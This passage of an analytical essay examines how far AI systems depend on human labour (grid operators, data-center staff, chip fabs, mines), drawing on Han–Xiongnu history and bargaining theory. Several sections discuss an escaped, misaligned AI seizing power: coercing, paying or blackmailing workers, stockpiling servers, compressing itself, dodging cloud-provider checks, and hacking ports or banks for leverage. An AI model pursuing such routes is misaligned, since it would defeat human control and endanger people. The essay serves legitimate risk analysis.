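Emperor Wu ended this arrangement. In 133 BCE he hid some 300,000 soldiers near the town of Mayi and tried to lure the chanyu into an ambush, but the chanyu noticed untended herds and turned back. The historian Sima Qian, writing within a few decades, reports that the border markets stayed open despite the hostilities, because the Xiongnu wanted the goods and the Han wanted the Xiongnu to keep coming. In 129 BCE four Han generals, each with 10,000 cavalry, attacked the Xiongnu at those markets.

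Ten years later Han armies crossed the Gobi desert. They claimed to have killed or captured between 80,000 and 90,000 people, but fewer than 30,000 of their 140,000 horses came back. Fighting continued on and off for decades. After a civil war among the Xiongnu, a chanyu named Huhanye submitted to the Han and visited the emperor in 51 BCE. He went home with 8,000 bolts of silk, and the Han sent his people 34,000 *hu* of grain, about 680,000 liters. A later chanyu who visited in 1 BCE received 30,000 bolts. Barfield argues that Huhanye submitted largely to get Chinese help against a rival, and that the Han accepted a show of obedience and paid well for it.

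The border markets were the clearest case of exchange, because both sides could have stayed away but wanted the markets badly enough to keep them open during a war.

The yearly payments were closer to extortion. The defector at the chanyu's court told Han envoys that unless the silk and grain were of full measure and good quality, Xiongnu horsemen would trample the harvest in the autumn. In return for the payments, the Xiongnu mainly refrained from attacking. Yet the payments were small. In 89 BCE the chanyu demanded 10,000 bolts of silk, 10,000 *shi* of wine and 5,000 *hu* of grain a year. That is about 100,000 liters of grain, enough to feed fewer than 300 people at a liter a day. The payments could supply a court and reward some chiefs, as Barfield's account requires, but they could not feed the population of the steppe. They also cost the Han far less than another march across the Gobi.

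The Han also did plenty of balancing against the Xiongnu. It bred horses and built up its cavalry, which is internal balancing and also the kind of imitation that Waltz expects. Around 139 BCE the emperor Wu sent an envoy, Zhang Qian, to seek an alliance with the Yuezhi, whom the Xiongnu had driven far to the west. The Yuezhi had settled on good land and declined to fight. The Han had more success with the Wusun, another steppe people, to whom it sent two princesses. The Wusun attacked the Xiongnu from the west in 71 BCE with 50,000 horsemen and, according to the Chinese record, took 700,000 animals.

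The same defector also worried about dependence. He urged the Xiongnu to ride through thorn bushes in their Chinese silks, to show that silk tore and that leather and felt did not. He warned that if they came to like Han goods, the Han could win them over with a fifth of what it had. His reasoning was much like Waltz's, even though the Xiongnu and the Han performed different functions. The Xiongnu do not seem to have followed his advice, given what they asked for in 89 BCE.

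Nicola Di Cosmo, in *Ancient China and Its Enemies* (2002), doubts that the herders needed China as much as Barfield thinks, citing the remains of farming settlements on the steppe. He traces the rise of the Xiongnu state to a military shock, the Chinese seizure of their pastures in the Ordos region in 215 BCE. Christopher Beckwith, in *Empires of the Silk Road* (2009), rejects the picture of needy and greedy nomads, and argues that they mostly wanted to trade and fought when Chinese governments closed markets or took land. Barfield's claim that steppe empires rose and fell together with united Chinese ones also has exceptions. The Turkic empire, for example, arose in 552 while two dynasties were competing for northern China, and each sent the Turks silk to keep them from helping the other.

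These criticisms matter for the comparison with AI. If Di Cosmo is right, the Xiongnu united for defense, and the case looks more like ordinary balancing between powers that happened to live differently. Even on Barfield's view, only the confederation needed China. A herding family could live without silk, whereas an AI system could not run without electricity.

The Xiongnu could also take much of what they wanted by force, since grain, cloth and captives can be carried off on horseback. An AI system might steal money or computer code, but it couldn't carry off a working power grid and the people who maintain it, so it would gain less from raiding than the Xiongnu did. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a party would attack people it needed every day, but it does count against the idea that different functions are enough to make parties trade instead of arming and forming alliances.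 The Han and the Xiongnu remained very different for generations, during which they traded, made payments, raided and looked for allies against each other.

### Branches of government and a fourth actor

Institutions with different functions also check each other in settings with much less violence. The United States Constitution has different institutions make laws, carry them out and judge cases, and relies on each to resist the others. James Madison explained in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings. The Court could not seize them, but Nixon gave them up. He resigned two weeks after the ruling, when Congress was close to impeaching him.

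The courts depend heavily on the institutions they check. They need Congress to fund them and the president's officials to enforce their rulings. The Constitution forbids Congress to cut the pay of sitting judges, and Alexander Hamilton gave the reason in *Federalist No. 79*: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." The courts can check Congress while depending on it partly because this rule stops Congress from exploiting their dependence. The Xiongnu and the Han had no such rule, and neither would an AI system that had escaped its owner.

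In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose bringing AI into an arrangement of this kind, modeled on the separation of powers and federalism. They describe society as a balance among people, the state and enterprises, and would add certain AI systems as a fourth actor that can check the other three and be checked by them. A system qualifies as an actor if others have to plan around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Their examples include software that freezes bank accounts and software that screens job applicants. They don't claim that AI systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

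The proposal is useful for tracing who has power over whom, including the power an AI system gains when an organization can no longer work without it. As a model for misaligned AI, it has two gaps. First, Madison's scheme needs officials who want to keep their powers and will defend them, and screening software has no such motive. *The Digital Gorilla* itself describes how Amazon dropped a recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's," and the tool did not resist. Second, no rule kept Amazon from deleting the tool, whereas a president who dislikes a ruling cannot abolish the Supreme Court.

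An independent misaligned system might well defend itself, which would close that gap but leave the more serious one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies, which already have institutions that can distribute power. Checks between branches of government stay mostly peaceful because each branch accepts a common constitution and expects the others to accept it too. People would have to persuade an independent system to accept a constitution, and they would need some reason to believe that it had.

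## What AI systems need people for

The people who keep AI systems running include power-plant operators, electricians, chip engineers, miners and truck drivers. The AI production stack is everything they work on, from the mine to the data center. If they all stopped work tomorrow, some parts of the stack would fail within hours and others would last for years.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Such a population would have to repair and eventually replace the power lines, buildings and chips it ran on. To keep growing, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. A system that only had to last a few years could put off most of that, but it would need electricity the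 whole time.

### Electricity and grid repair

Control-room operators match electricity supply to demand and respond to alarms, while other workers deliver fuel and repair lines. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column by an engineer who writes as SDStaff Una for the question-and-answer site The Straight Dope, estimates how long North American power plants would run if their staff vanished within a few hours.

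Coal plants would probably shut down first. Bulldozers push the coal onto conveyors that fill bunkers with 8 to 24 hours' worth, and operators have to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una expected many of these plants to shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines can run with very little attention, and Una had worked at a plant that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But the pipelines that feed gas turbines would lose pressure in one to three days. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants days or weeks.

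The grid would fail before many of its plants did. When one plant drops out, voltage falls elsewhere and automatic protection disconnects more of the network. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours. Coal supplied half of US electricity when the column was written. It now supplies less than a fifth, and gas, wind and solar supply much more, so the estimates for single plants matter less now. Cascading failure is still a danger, because solar farms and gas turbines share a grid that someone has to balance.

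A small crew would make a big difference. Una thought that operators with some warning could split the grid into islands and cut off most customers. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more. Skilled labor would then be the limit. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that a nuclear plant needs hundreds of specialists to refuel it every 18 to 24 months. They also warn that energy companies could run out of control-room staff within weeks, since one infection can put a whole shift in quarantine.

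Data centers have their own generators, with enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours or more, according to Practical Engineering (2022). National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) puts the failure rate of backup generators in general at 40 percent. It also says that an automated local grid with solar panels or wind turbines and batteries might run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. Such a grid would meet an AI system's most urgent need, electricity, at least until something broke.

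Software already controls much of the moment-to-moment operation of power plants, but repair is far less automated. Utilities have begun to use robots for some jobs on live wires, but crews still drive the robots to the site and set them up. An AI system's files would survive a blackout on disk, but somebody would have to restore the power and restart the system.

### Cooling and data-center maintenance

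Many of the newest AI chips are cooled by liquid pumped through plates on top of them. If the pumps lose power, a chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second and shut down, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Vertiv has an interest in this claim because it sells such protection, but there is little doubt about the physics.

That figure is for a pump failure, and pumps can run for a long time without anyone touching them. For upkeep, Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends flushing the system before use, maintaining the fluid, installing spare pumps and monitoring everything around the clock. A well-built system might go weeks or months before someone had to fix a leak or a clogged filter.

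Few people work at each data center. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana site, compared with a construction force of roughly 5,000. Microsoft plans to employ up to 600 people at a campus in Indiana, including facility engineers, mechanics, cooling technicians and guards. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) gives a higher figure for Oracle, whose sites typically have more than a thousand workers as they begin operating and grow. Pitcock is an Oracle executive making the case for local jobs, but part of the gap may come from ongoing construction. *Inside today's AI data centers* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes campuses that developers build in phases over decades, while older buildings need refitting for new hardware.

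Operators are cautious about automating this work. The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 percent of operators would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms. Only 31 percent would let it adjust equipment such as cooling within set limits, and 16 percent would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. These figures measure trust rather than ability, so they could rise quickly. In the same survey, 53 percent had trouble finding qualified staff, which gives them a reason to automate.

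One experiment suggests that data centers need less hands-on repair than they get. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed data center in 117 feet of water off Orkney, Scotland, and left it there for two years. Only eight of its 855 servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*. Microsoft had expected fewer failures, partly because no one would be inside to bump into things. The company later dropped the project, although the executive in charge said it had worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. People still monitored the servers and supplied the power, and the servers didn't use modern AI chips. Even so, operators can sometimes leave broken machines in place and keep running the rest.

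### Failed chips

AI chips fail often enough that large training runs are designed to tolerate failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. With 100,000 GPUs, the expected rate is one failure every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole job for 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time would be productive. The paper's method keeps most of the GPUs working while the affected group restarts, which raises the figure to 80 percent.

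Software does most of this recovery. When the Meta team deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, its diagnostic tool identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time. The hard cases were chips that kept running but produced wrong numbers. Engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. AI systems could probably do much of that diagnosis themselves, since it is done on a computer, but they couldn't physically replace the machines.

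A restart can also fix some interruptions, with no need to replace a chip. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and that restarting the processes could resolve 73 percent of failures in a study of 256 GPUs. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM for hardware failures, many of which needed repair by the vendor.

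These rates give a rough idea of how long a stock of chips would last if nobody replaced any. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at about one per 50,000 hours. If every such failure were permanent and happened at random, 84 percent of the chips would still work after one year, and half would still work after about four years. At a failure rate of 5 percent a month, half would be gone in under 14 months. Both calculations count every failure as permanent, which overstates the losses, but they also ignore wear, which understates them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. Operators in the Uptime survey replaced servers after about 41 months, but often because better ones were available.

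A large AI model can run on a few servers, so a system that began with 100,000 chips could lose nearly all of them and keep running. At the rates above, failures alone would take seven to 26 years to reduce 100,000 chips to 1,000, though wear would probably do it sooner. By then the system would have far fewer copies and work more slowly, but the chips would have outlasted the electricity by years.

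### Chip factories and tacit knowledge

Semiconductor factories, or fabs, are already among the most automated workplaces. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers from one machine to the next, but people still install and repair the machines, adjust their settings and work out why a batch came out badly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024 and expected its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, had more than 40,000 employees, and it sends its own engineers to service the machines at customers' fabs.

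If everyone involved in making chips stopped work, existing AI systems would keep running at first, but their chips would wear out over the following years and there would be no new ones to replace them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. They gained this knowledge through practice and have mostly not written it down.

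Cotra gives two replies. AI companies might already have trained their systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable. Or the systems might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

TSMC's experience in Arizona supports part of each side's argument. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first fab there because it could not find enough people skilled in installing the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. The fab was producing chips in volume by the end of 2024. Even TSMC found its own knowledge hard to transfer, but it managed in a year or two because the experts were alive to teach it. Cotra's first reply also relies on living experts. Her second doesn't, but a wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced fab, and cleverness would do little to shorten that. Engineers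 can test single steps faster, but a system learning alone would still have to wait a long time to find out whether the steps worked together, while its own chips were aging.

### Mining and transport

Lee also mentions mines. If AI systems need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. Driverless trucks have worked at Chile's Gabriela Mistral copper mine since 2008, but people still maintain them and handle the explosives.

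If people stopped mining, AI systems would be affected slowly, except by the loss of fuel. A coal plant would run out of coal in about two months. Shortages of quartz or copper would matter only for building or repairing equipment, and stockpiles would delay those shortages. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene shut the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply much of the world's high-purity quartz for making silicon, for weeks, but chip production continued.

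The effect of losing transport depends on the cargo. Backup generators would need diesel within days, while a large transformer might not be needed for years. But a transformer can weigh hundreds of tons and take two years or more to arrive once ordered. Lee expects driverless trucks and specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with a person unloading the truck or fixing the robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest. Lee and Cotra differ by decades on how soon that might happen.

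### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and she wants a detailed map of the stack that would show what people and robots do at each stage. Lee agreed with her figure, but his agreement is weak evidence for it, because he had said earlier in the conversation that a heavily automated future might still need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

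Nobody has measured how many people AI systems need, partly because there is no obvious place to stop counting. At the big data center in Abilene, Texas, the developer has promised 57 permanent jobs, and Quartz reports that one of its partners plans to hire over 100 people. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) projects 2,350 ongoing jobs, because it includes jobs in power supply and jobs supported by the spending that the project brings to the area. None of these figures includes the technicians in Taiwan who made the chips, or the farmers who grow the technicians' food.

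Most of these people also work for everyone else. A lineworker in Texas keeps the power on for houses, hospitals and a data center, and it's not clear what fraction of the lineworker's job to count. The count also depends on how many AI systems have to keep running and for how long. Keeping a few copies going for a year might take hundreds of people, whereas replacing the world's AI chips every five years takes several industries.

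Even a much better-defined count is very uncertain. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many American workers would have to work in person to keep society functioning in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. They began with 55 million people whom state orders had classed as essential during COVID-19. Two ways of narrowing that list left 14 million and 45 million. Their own estimate was 27 million, with a 90 percent interval from 14 to 48 million. The United States has good employment statistics, so most of that spread comes from judgments about which jobs are vital. Counting the people AI systems need would require the same judgments for every country in the supply chain.

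### Whether killing everyone would be suicide for an AI

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would not win either. The power grid would fail, the AI's chips would wear out, and nobody would be left to make more, so an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself.

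AI Impacts argues that even if an AI system had worked out how to do all the jobs it needs people for, it couldn't be sure of this without trying, and it would be staking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have excellent hands and still couldn't run a chip factory.

The AI could test its skills first. According to AI Impacts, people could detect this much more easily than hidden goals, because a chip factory or a private power grid is hard to conceal. But the AI might not need a secret factory. Cotra expects chip companies to race to automate their own plants, and a misaligned system working for one of them could learn the whole job openly, using the company's electricity.

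Or the AI could keep some people working, by force or persuasion, until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks the AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, which would be harder than persuading a chosen few. But many suppliers don't know or care who their customers are, and a crew that replaces a transformer rarely asks what the servers it powers are doing. Readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, point out that an AI could earn money from remote work and pay people to do physical jobs, or blackmail them. Lee answers that a big project, such as a factory for military robots, would need permits and a large workforce, and someone would report it. This is a good argument about projects of that size, but it applies less well to buying spare parts.

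Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this, but notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. It also admits that murder-suicide happens among humans, so dependence does not protect people from an AI that is willing to die.

A reader's comment under the post makes the broader criticism that the post never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious partial workarounds. This seems right. An AI could choose a site near a hydroelectric dam, stockpile servers, and leave broken ones in place, as Microsoft did in its undersea data center. Cotra mentions that AI systems could compress themselves into smaller models to fit more copies on the same chips. With a few hundred cooperative people to maintain the dam and the cooling, such a system might last for years. It would still have no supply of new chips,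 so it would have to learn to make them or find someone who could.

Most of the workarounds keep some people alive, so they weaken the argument less than they might seem to. Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not survive either. But she adds that they could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for physical work. On this argument, a dependent AI has a strong reason not to cause human extinction but much less reason not to seize power.

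### Which tests of likeness AI systems fail

Waltz's "like units" make their own decisions, duplicate one another's tasks, and work to preserve some independence. Present AI systems clearly don't meet the second condition, because they do few of the physical jobs that keep them running. Even in a very dependent state like Singapore, residents run the power plants and repair the cables, but an AI system has no population of its own to do this work.

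AI systems also lack political autonomy, since companies own them. They could gain autonomy without becoming self-sufficient, or the reverse. A copy that escaped to rented servers might make its own decisions but still need electricians. If a company ran its mines, fabs and power plants entirely with robots, the AI systems in charge would duplicate the tasks of a state but remain the company's property.

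Whether AI systems strive for independence is harder to judge, because the idea hardly applies to a system whose only aims come from its owner. It would apply more to a misaligned system, and Cotra suggests that steps toward self-sufficiency would be one sign of an attempted takeover.

AI systems need particular people rather than humanity as a whole. *Relay* (2020) reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US electricity industry identified a small group of highly skilled workers who were essential and could not work from home. An AI system needs people like them today and will need chip technicians within a few years, but it does not need most of the world's population, at least directly. Even 80 million people, toward the upper end of Cotra's guess, would be about 1 percent of humanity.

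AI systems also need some of the other 99 percent, because electricians need food, doctors and somewhere to live, but providing these doesn't take eight billion people. The workers who matter most live under different governments, some of them rivals, so an AI system could be on good terms with one group while fighting another. Losing the local grid operator's cooperation could stop it within days, whereas losing Taiwan's might not hurt it for years.

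## When dependence gives one side power over the other

A grid operator who can shut down an AI system within days has some power over it. The extent of that power depends on whether the system could find another electricity supplier and what the operator would lose if the system stopped working.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied the same problem between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a country in two ways. It brings in goods the country could use in a war (the supply effect), and it gives the country influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped (the influence effect). The influence effect is larger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to replace.

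Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, often at prices above the world market, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade. Germany could have managed without Bulgarian tobacco, but Bulgarian farmers had no other buyer who would pay as much. In March 1941 Bulgaria joined the Axis. Trade was only one reason, since German troops were waiting across the Danube and Germany had helped Bulgaria recover lost territory. Yugoslavia also relied heavily on German trade, and its government joined the Axis later that month. Army officers overthrew the government two days later, and Germany invaded.

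In a 1978 essay, Hirschman added that he had overlooked a weakness of the stronger side. A large country divides its attention among many partners, while a small country that depends on it focuses mostly on that relationship, so the small country may try harder to end the dependence than the large one tries to keep it. An AI system that needed one company's power plants would probably be in the small country's position.

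### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. China then kept more of its masks for its own people, and American shops ran out. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks (Fishman 2026, *How to Fight an Economic War*). Rare earths, the metals in many strong magnets, are much harder to replace. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply, and a typical new mine takes nine years to start producing.

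Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye named this difference in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). *Sensitivity* is how much a disruption harms a country before it has had time to change its policies. *Vulnerability* is how much the disruption still harms it after it has made whatever changes it can. The United States was sensitive but not very vulnerable to the loss of Chinese masks, whereas it is vulnerable to the loss of Chinese rare earths. Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability was usually the better guide to who had power over whom.

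An AI system in a single data center is very sensitive to a power cut, since the center's generators have fuel for only a day or two. It is much less vulnerable if it can copy itself to servers on another grid before the fuel runs out. AI systems as a whole would still be vulnerable to losing electricity everywhere, but no single supplier could cause that.

Keohane and Nye describe unequal cases as "asymmetric interdependence." Waltz dislikes the phrase because it makes the parties sound as if they were on the same footing. If one party needs the other much more, he would rather call the needier party dependent and the other relatively independent. People would lose a lot if they gave up AI today, but they could go on living, as they did a few years ago. AI systems could not do without people. Saying only that each needs the other leaves out this difference, which largely decides the terms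 between them.

### How the two sides might divide 100

Bargaining theory gives a simple way to calculate how dependence affects each side's share. Suppose people and AI systems can produce 100 together, while people alone can produce 40 and AI systems alone can produce nothing. What each side would have without a deal, here 40 and 0, is its outside option. Cooperation therefore adds a surplus of 60. In the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution, two otherwise equally placed bargainers each get their outside option plus half the surplus. People get 40 + 30 = 70, and the AI systems get 0 + 30 = 30.

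Now suppose the AI systems become able to produce 50 on their own. The surplus shrinks to 10, so people get 45 and the AI systems get 55. People have lost 25 even though they are as productive as before and total output is the same.

If *T* is total output, *h* is what people can produce alone and *a* is what AI systems can produce alone, then people get

(*T* + *h* − *a*) / 2.

People therefore lose half a unit for each unit that AI systems learn to produce alone, and another half for each unit that people forget how to produce.

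| | People alone | AIs alone | Together | People get | AIs get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs fully dependent | 40 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| AIs partly self-sufficient | 40 | 50 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| People have lost skills | 10 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Same, but a larger economy | 10 | 0 | 200 | 105 | 95 |

As the AI systems become less dependent, each side also loses less if the arrangement breaks down. When the AI systems are fully dependent, each side would lose 30 by walking away. When they can produce 50 alone, each side would lose only 5, so a small quarrel could end the arrangement. If the AI systems could produce more than 60 alone, they would have no reason to make a deal on any terms that people would accept.

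The even split of the surplus is an assumption, and a more patient or more skillful bargainer might get more than half. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky also showed in 1986 that the numbers in the formula should usually be what each side has to live on while a dispute lasts. The chance to leave for good affects the split only if leaving would be better than the deal on offer. A strike fund, for example, strengthens a union even though its members mean to go back to work. For an AI system, a month's fuel and a room full of spare parts might help more in a negotiation than a plan to have its own chip factory in ten years.

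### Rival suppliers

People are not one party, so they can lose most of their advantage. Suppose that two rival countries could each produce 20 alone, and that the AI systems need electricity and repairs from only one of them. A deal with either country would add 60. If the countries bargained together, they would get 70 between them, as before. If they bargain separately, the first might ask for 30 of the 60, but the second would accept 25 rather than get nothing, and the first would then accept 20. The countries keep undercutting each other until people have little more than 40 and the AI systems have nearly 60. The AI systems still can't produce anything alone, but their outside option in talks with one country is now a deal with the other.

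The result is different if the AI systems need both countries, perhaps one for electricity and the other for chips, because either country could then block the arrangement. If all three parties divided the surplus equally, each would get 20, leaving people with 80 and the AI systems with 20. People would do better than if the two countries bargained as one. In 1988, Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky found the same pattern among trade unions. Workers gained by joining a single union if they could replace each other, but could gain by staying in separate unions if the firm needed their work in combination.

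Electricity mostly fits the first case and advanced chips the second. Dozens of countries could power a data center, but most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, which relies on ASML's machines. This weakens people's position, because a refusal to supply electricity would hurt AI systems sooner than a refusal to supply chips, but AI systems could replace electricity suppliers more easily.

Separate suppliers also have little reason to think about humanity's bargaining position. Suppose a firm sells an AI system equipment that lets it produce 10 more units a year on its own. By the formula above, people as a whole lose 5 units a year for as long as the equipment lasts. The firm bears almost none of that loss, so it would accept a price far below what everyone else loses, and a firm that refused might lose the order to a competitor.

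Competition can help people as well. If several AI systems compete for the same power plant, its owner can use their rival offers to get better terms. But copies of one system might find it easier than people would to agree on a price and stick to it.

### Chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how some suppliers become much harder to bypass than others. A bank gains more from joining a payment network that other banks already use, so each new member makes the busiest part of the network busier. Firms build these networks to save money or to dominate a market, and much of the world's business ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others. It can cut off an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also collect information about who is dealing with whom, which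 they call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network. Germany's hold over Bulgaria came from how much Germany bought, whereas a hub's owner might buy very little from the party it cuts off.

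Control of a hub also depends on law and allies. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT's traffic and cut countries off from the service, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could require American companies to hand over data, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

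Cloud companies, which rent out servers, would be the obvious hubs for an AI system that had escaped its owner. According to Fishman, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have more than 70 percent of the world market. If governments required them to check who was renting large numbers of chips, an AI system would find it much harder to obtain computing power unnoticed. It could still turn to smaller providers, privately owned machines or stolen accounts. The United States would also hold most of this power over AI systems, so people elsewhere would have to rely on the American government to use it as they wished.

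For Fishman, a market is a true chokepoint if one country or a close coalition dominates it, the target has no substitute in the short run, and the country that cuts off supply suffers much less than the target. AI chips nearly meet the first two conditions, since Nvidia sells more than 85 percent of them. It is doubtful that they meet the third, because people use the same chips. A general halt in chip production would hurt human businesses long before it stopped a misaligned AI system that had a stockpile, and a halt aimed only at that system would require knowing which customers were acting for it.

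A party can also gain leverage by blocking goods that it doesn't supply. After the American and Israeli war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran used cheap drones and missiles to strike a small number of ships near the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stopped sailing, while those carrying Iranian oil went through freely. Iran had found a way to close the strait only to others. Analysts had assumed that it would not close the strait because it needed the route itself. An AI system skilled at breaking into networks might likewise shut down a port or a bank that it had never worked for, so it would have something to bargain with even if nobody wanted its services.

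### When people depend on AI systems

In the third row of the table, people lose bargaining power without any AI system becoming more self-sufficient. They can produce only 10 alone, perhaps because firms have closed the departments that used to do the work and nobody has trained new staff. In the fourth row, total output has doubled as well. People now get 105, up from 70 at the start, so they might not notice a problem. But their share has fallen from 70 percent to just over half, and a breakdown would leave them with a quarter of what they could once produce alone.

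*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies without any AI system trying to seize power. It gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people even moderately well. People influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human labor, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. According to the paper, the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending, which comes largely from those wages, makes up about 70 percent.

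If AI systems did most of the work, much less money would flow to workers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster companies that let AI decide, so even managers who disliked the change would adopt it. Firms and students might also stop investing in human skills as soon as they expected AI to take over a job, even before it did.

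The argument is strongest on how competition makes it hard to stop, and less convincing on why people who do no work must lose their influence. Pensioners produce little, yet many governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on human labor, and that workers would no longer be there to support them. Nobody can test this properly, because every country so far has needed many people's labor. Some oil-rich monarchies come close, since foreign workers and oil revenue support the citizens, who are often well off but have little say in government.

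AI adoption figures don't measure this kind of dependence. A regular US Census Bureau survey found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 percent in late 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. The share has surely risen since. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that could not operate without it. A better measure would be how long a firm, hospital or ministry would take to resume its work if its AI systems stopped, and how much it would have to pay for the staff to do so. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the survey shows at best how many firms would be sensitive to a stoppage, and almost nothing about how vulnerable they would be.

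Today, any power that comes from this reliance belongs to the companies that own the AI systems and to the governments with authority over them. Fishman suggests that businesses around the world could come to depend on American AI models, which would give Washington another chokepoint. An AI system would gain this power only if it could decide for itself to refuse work and people could not easily switch to another system. It might also have the advantage that Farrell and Newman describe for hubs, since a system that handles a company's mail and accounts has access to a great deal of information about its business.

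### Does trade keep states at peace?

If mutual dependence makes fighting more harmful to both sides, states that trade heavily with each other should fight less. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, tested this with data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They counted a militarized dispute whenever one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other, and a fatal dispute when at least one soldier died. To measure dependence, they divided the trade between two states by each state's gross domestic product (GDP) and took the lower figure, reasoning that the state with less to lose is freer to start a fight.

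Peace also encourages trade, so the two could occur together even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether trade in the previous seven years helped predict fatal disputes after controlling for disputes in those same years, and found that it did. For neighboring states with little trade, few shared international organizations and undemocratic governments, the chance of a new fatal dispute was 0.86 percent a year. With a high level of trade and everything else the same, it was 0.58 percent, about a third lower.

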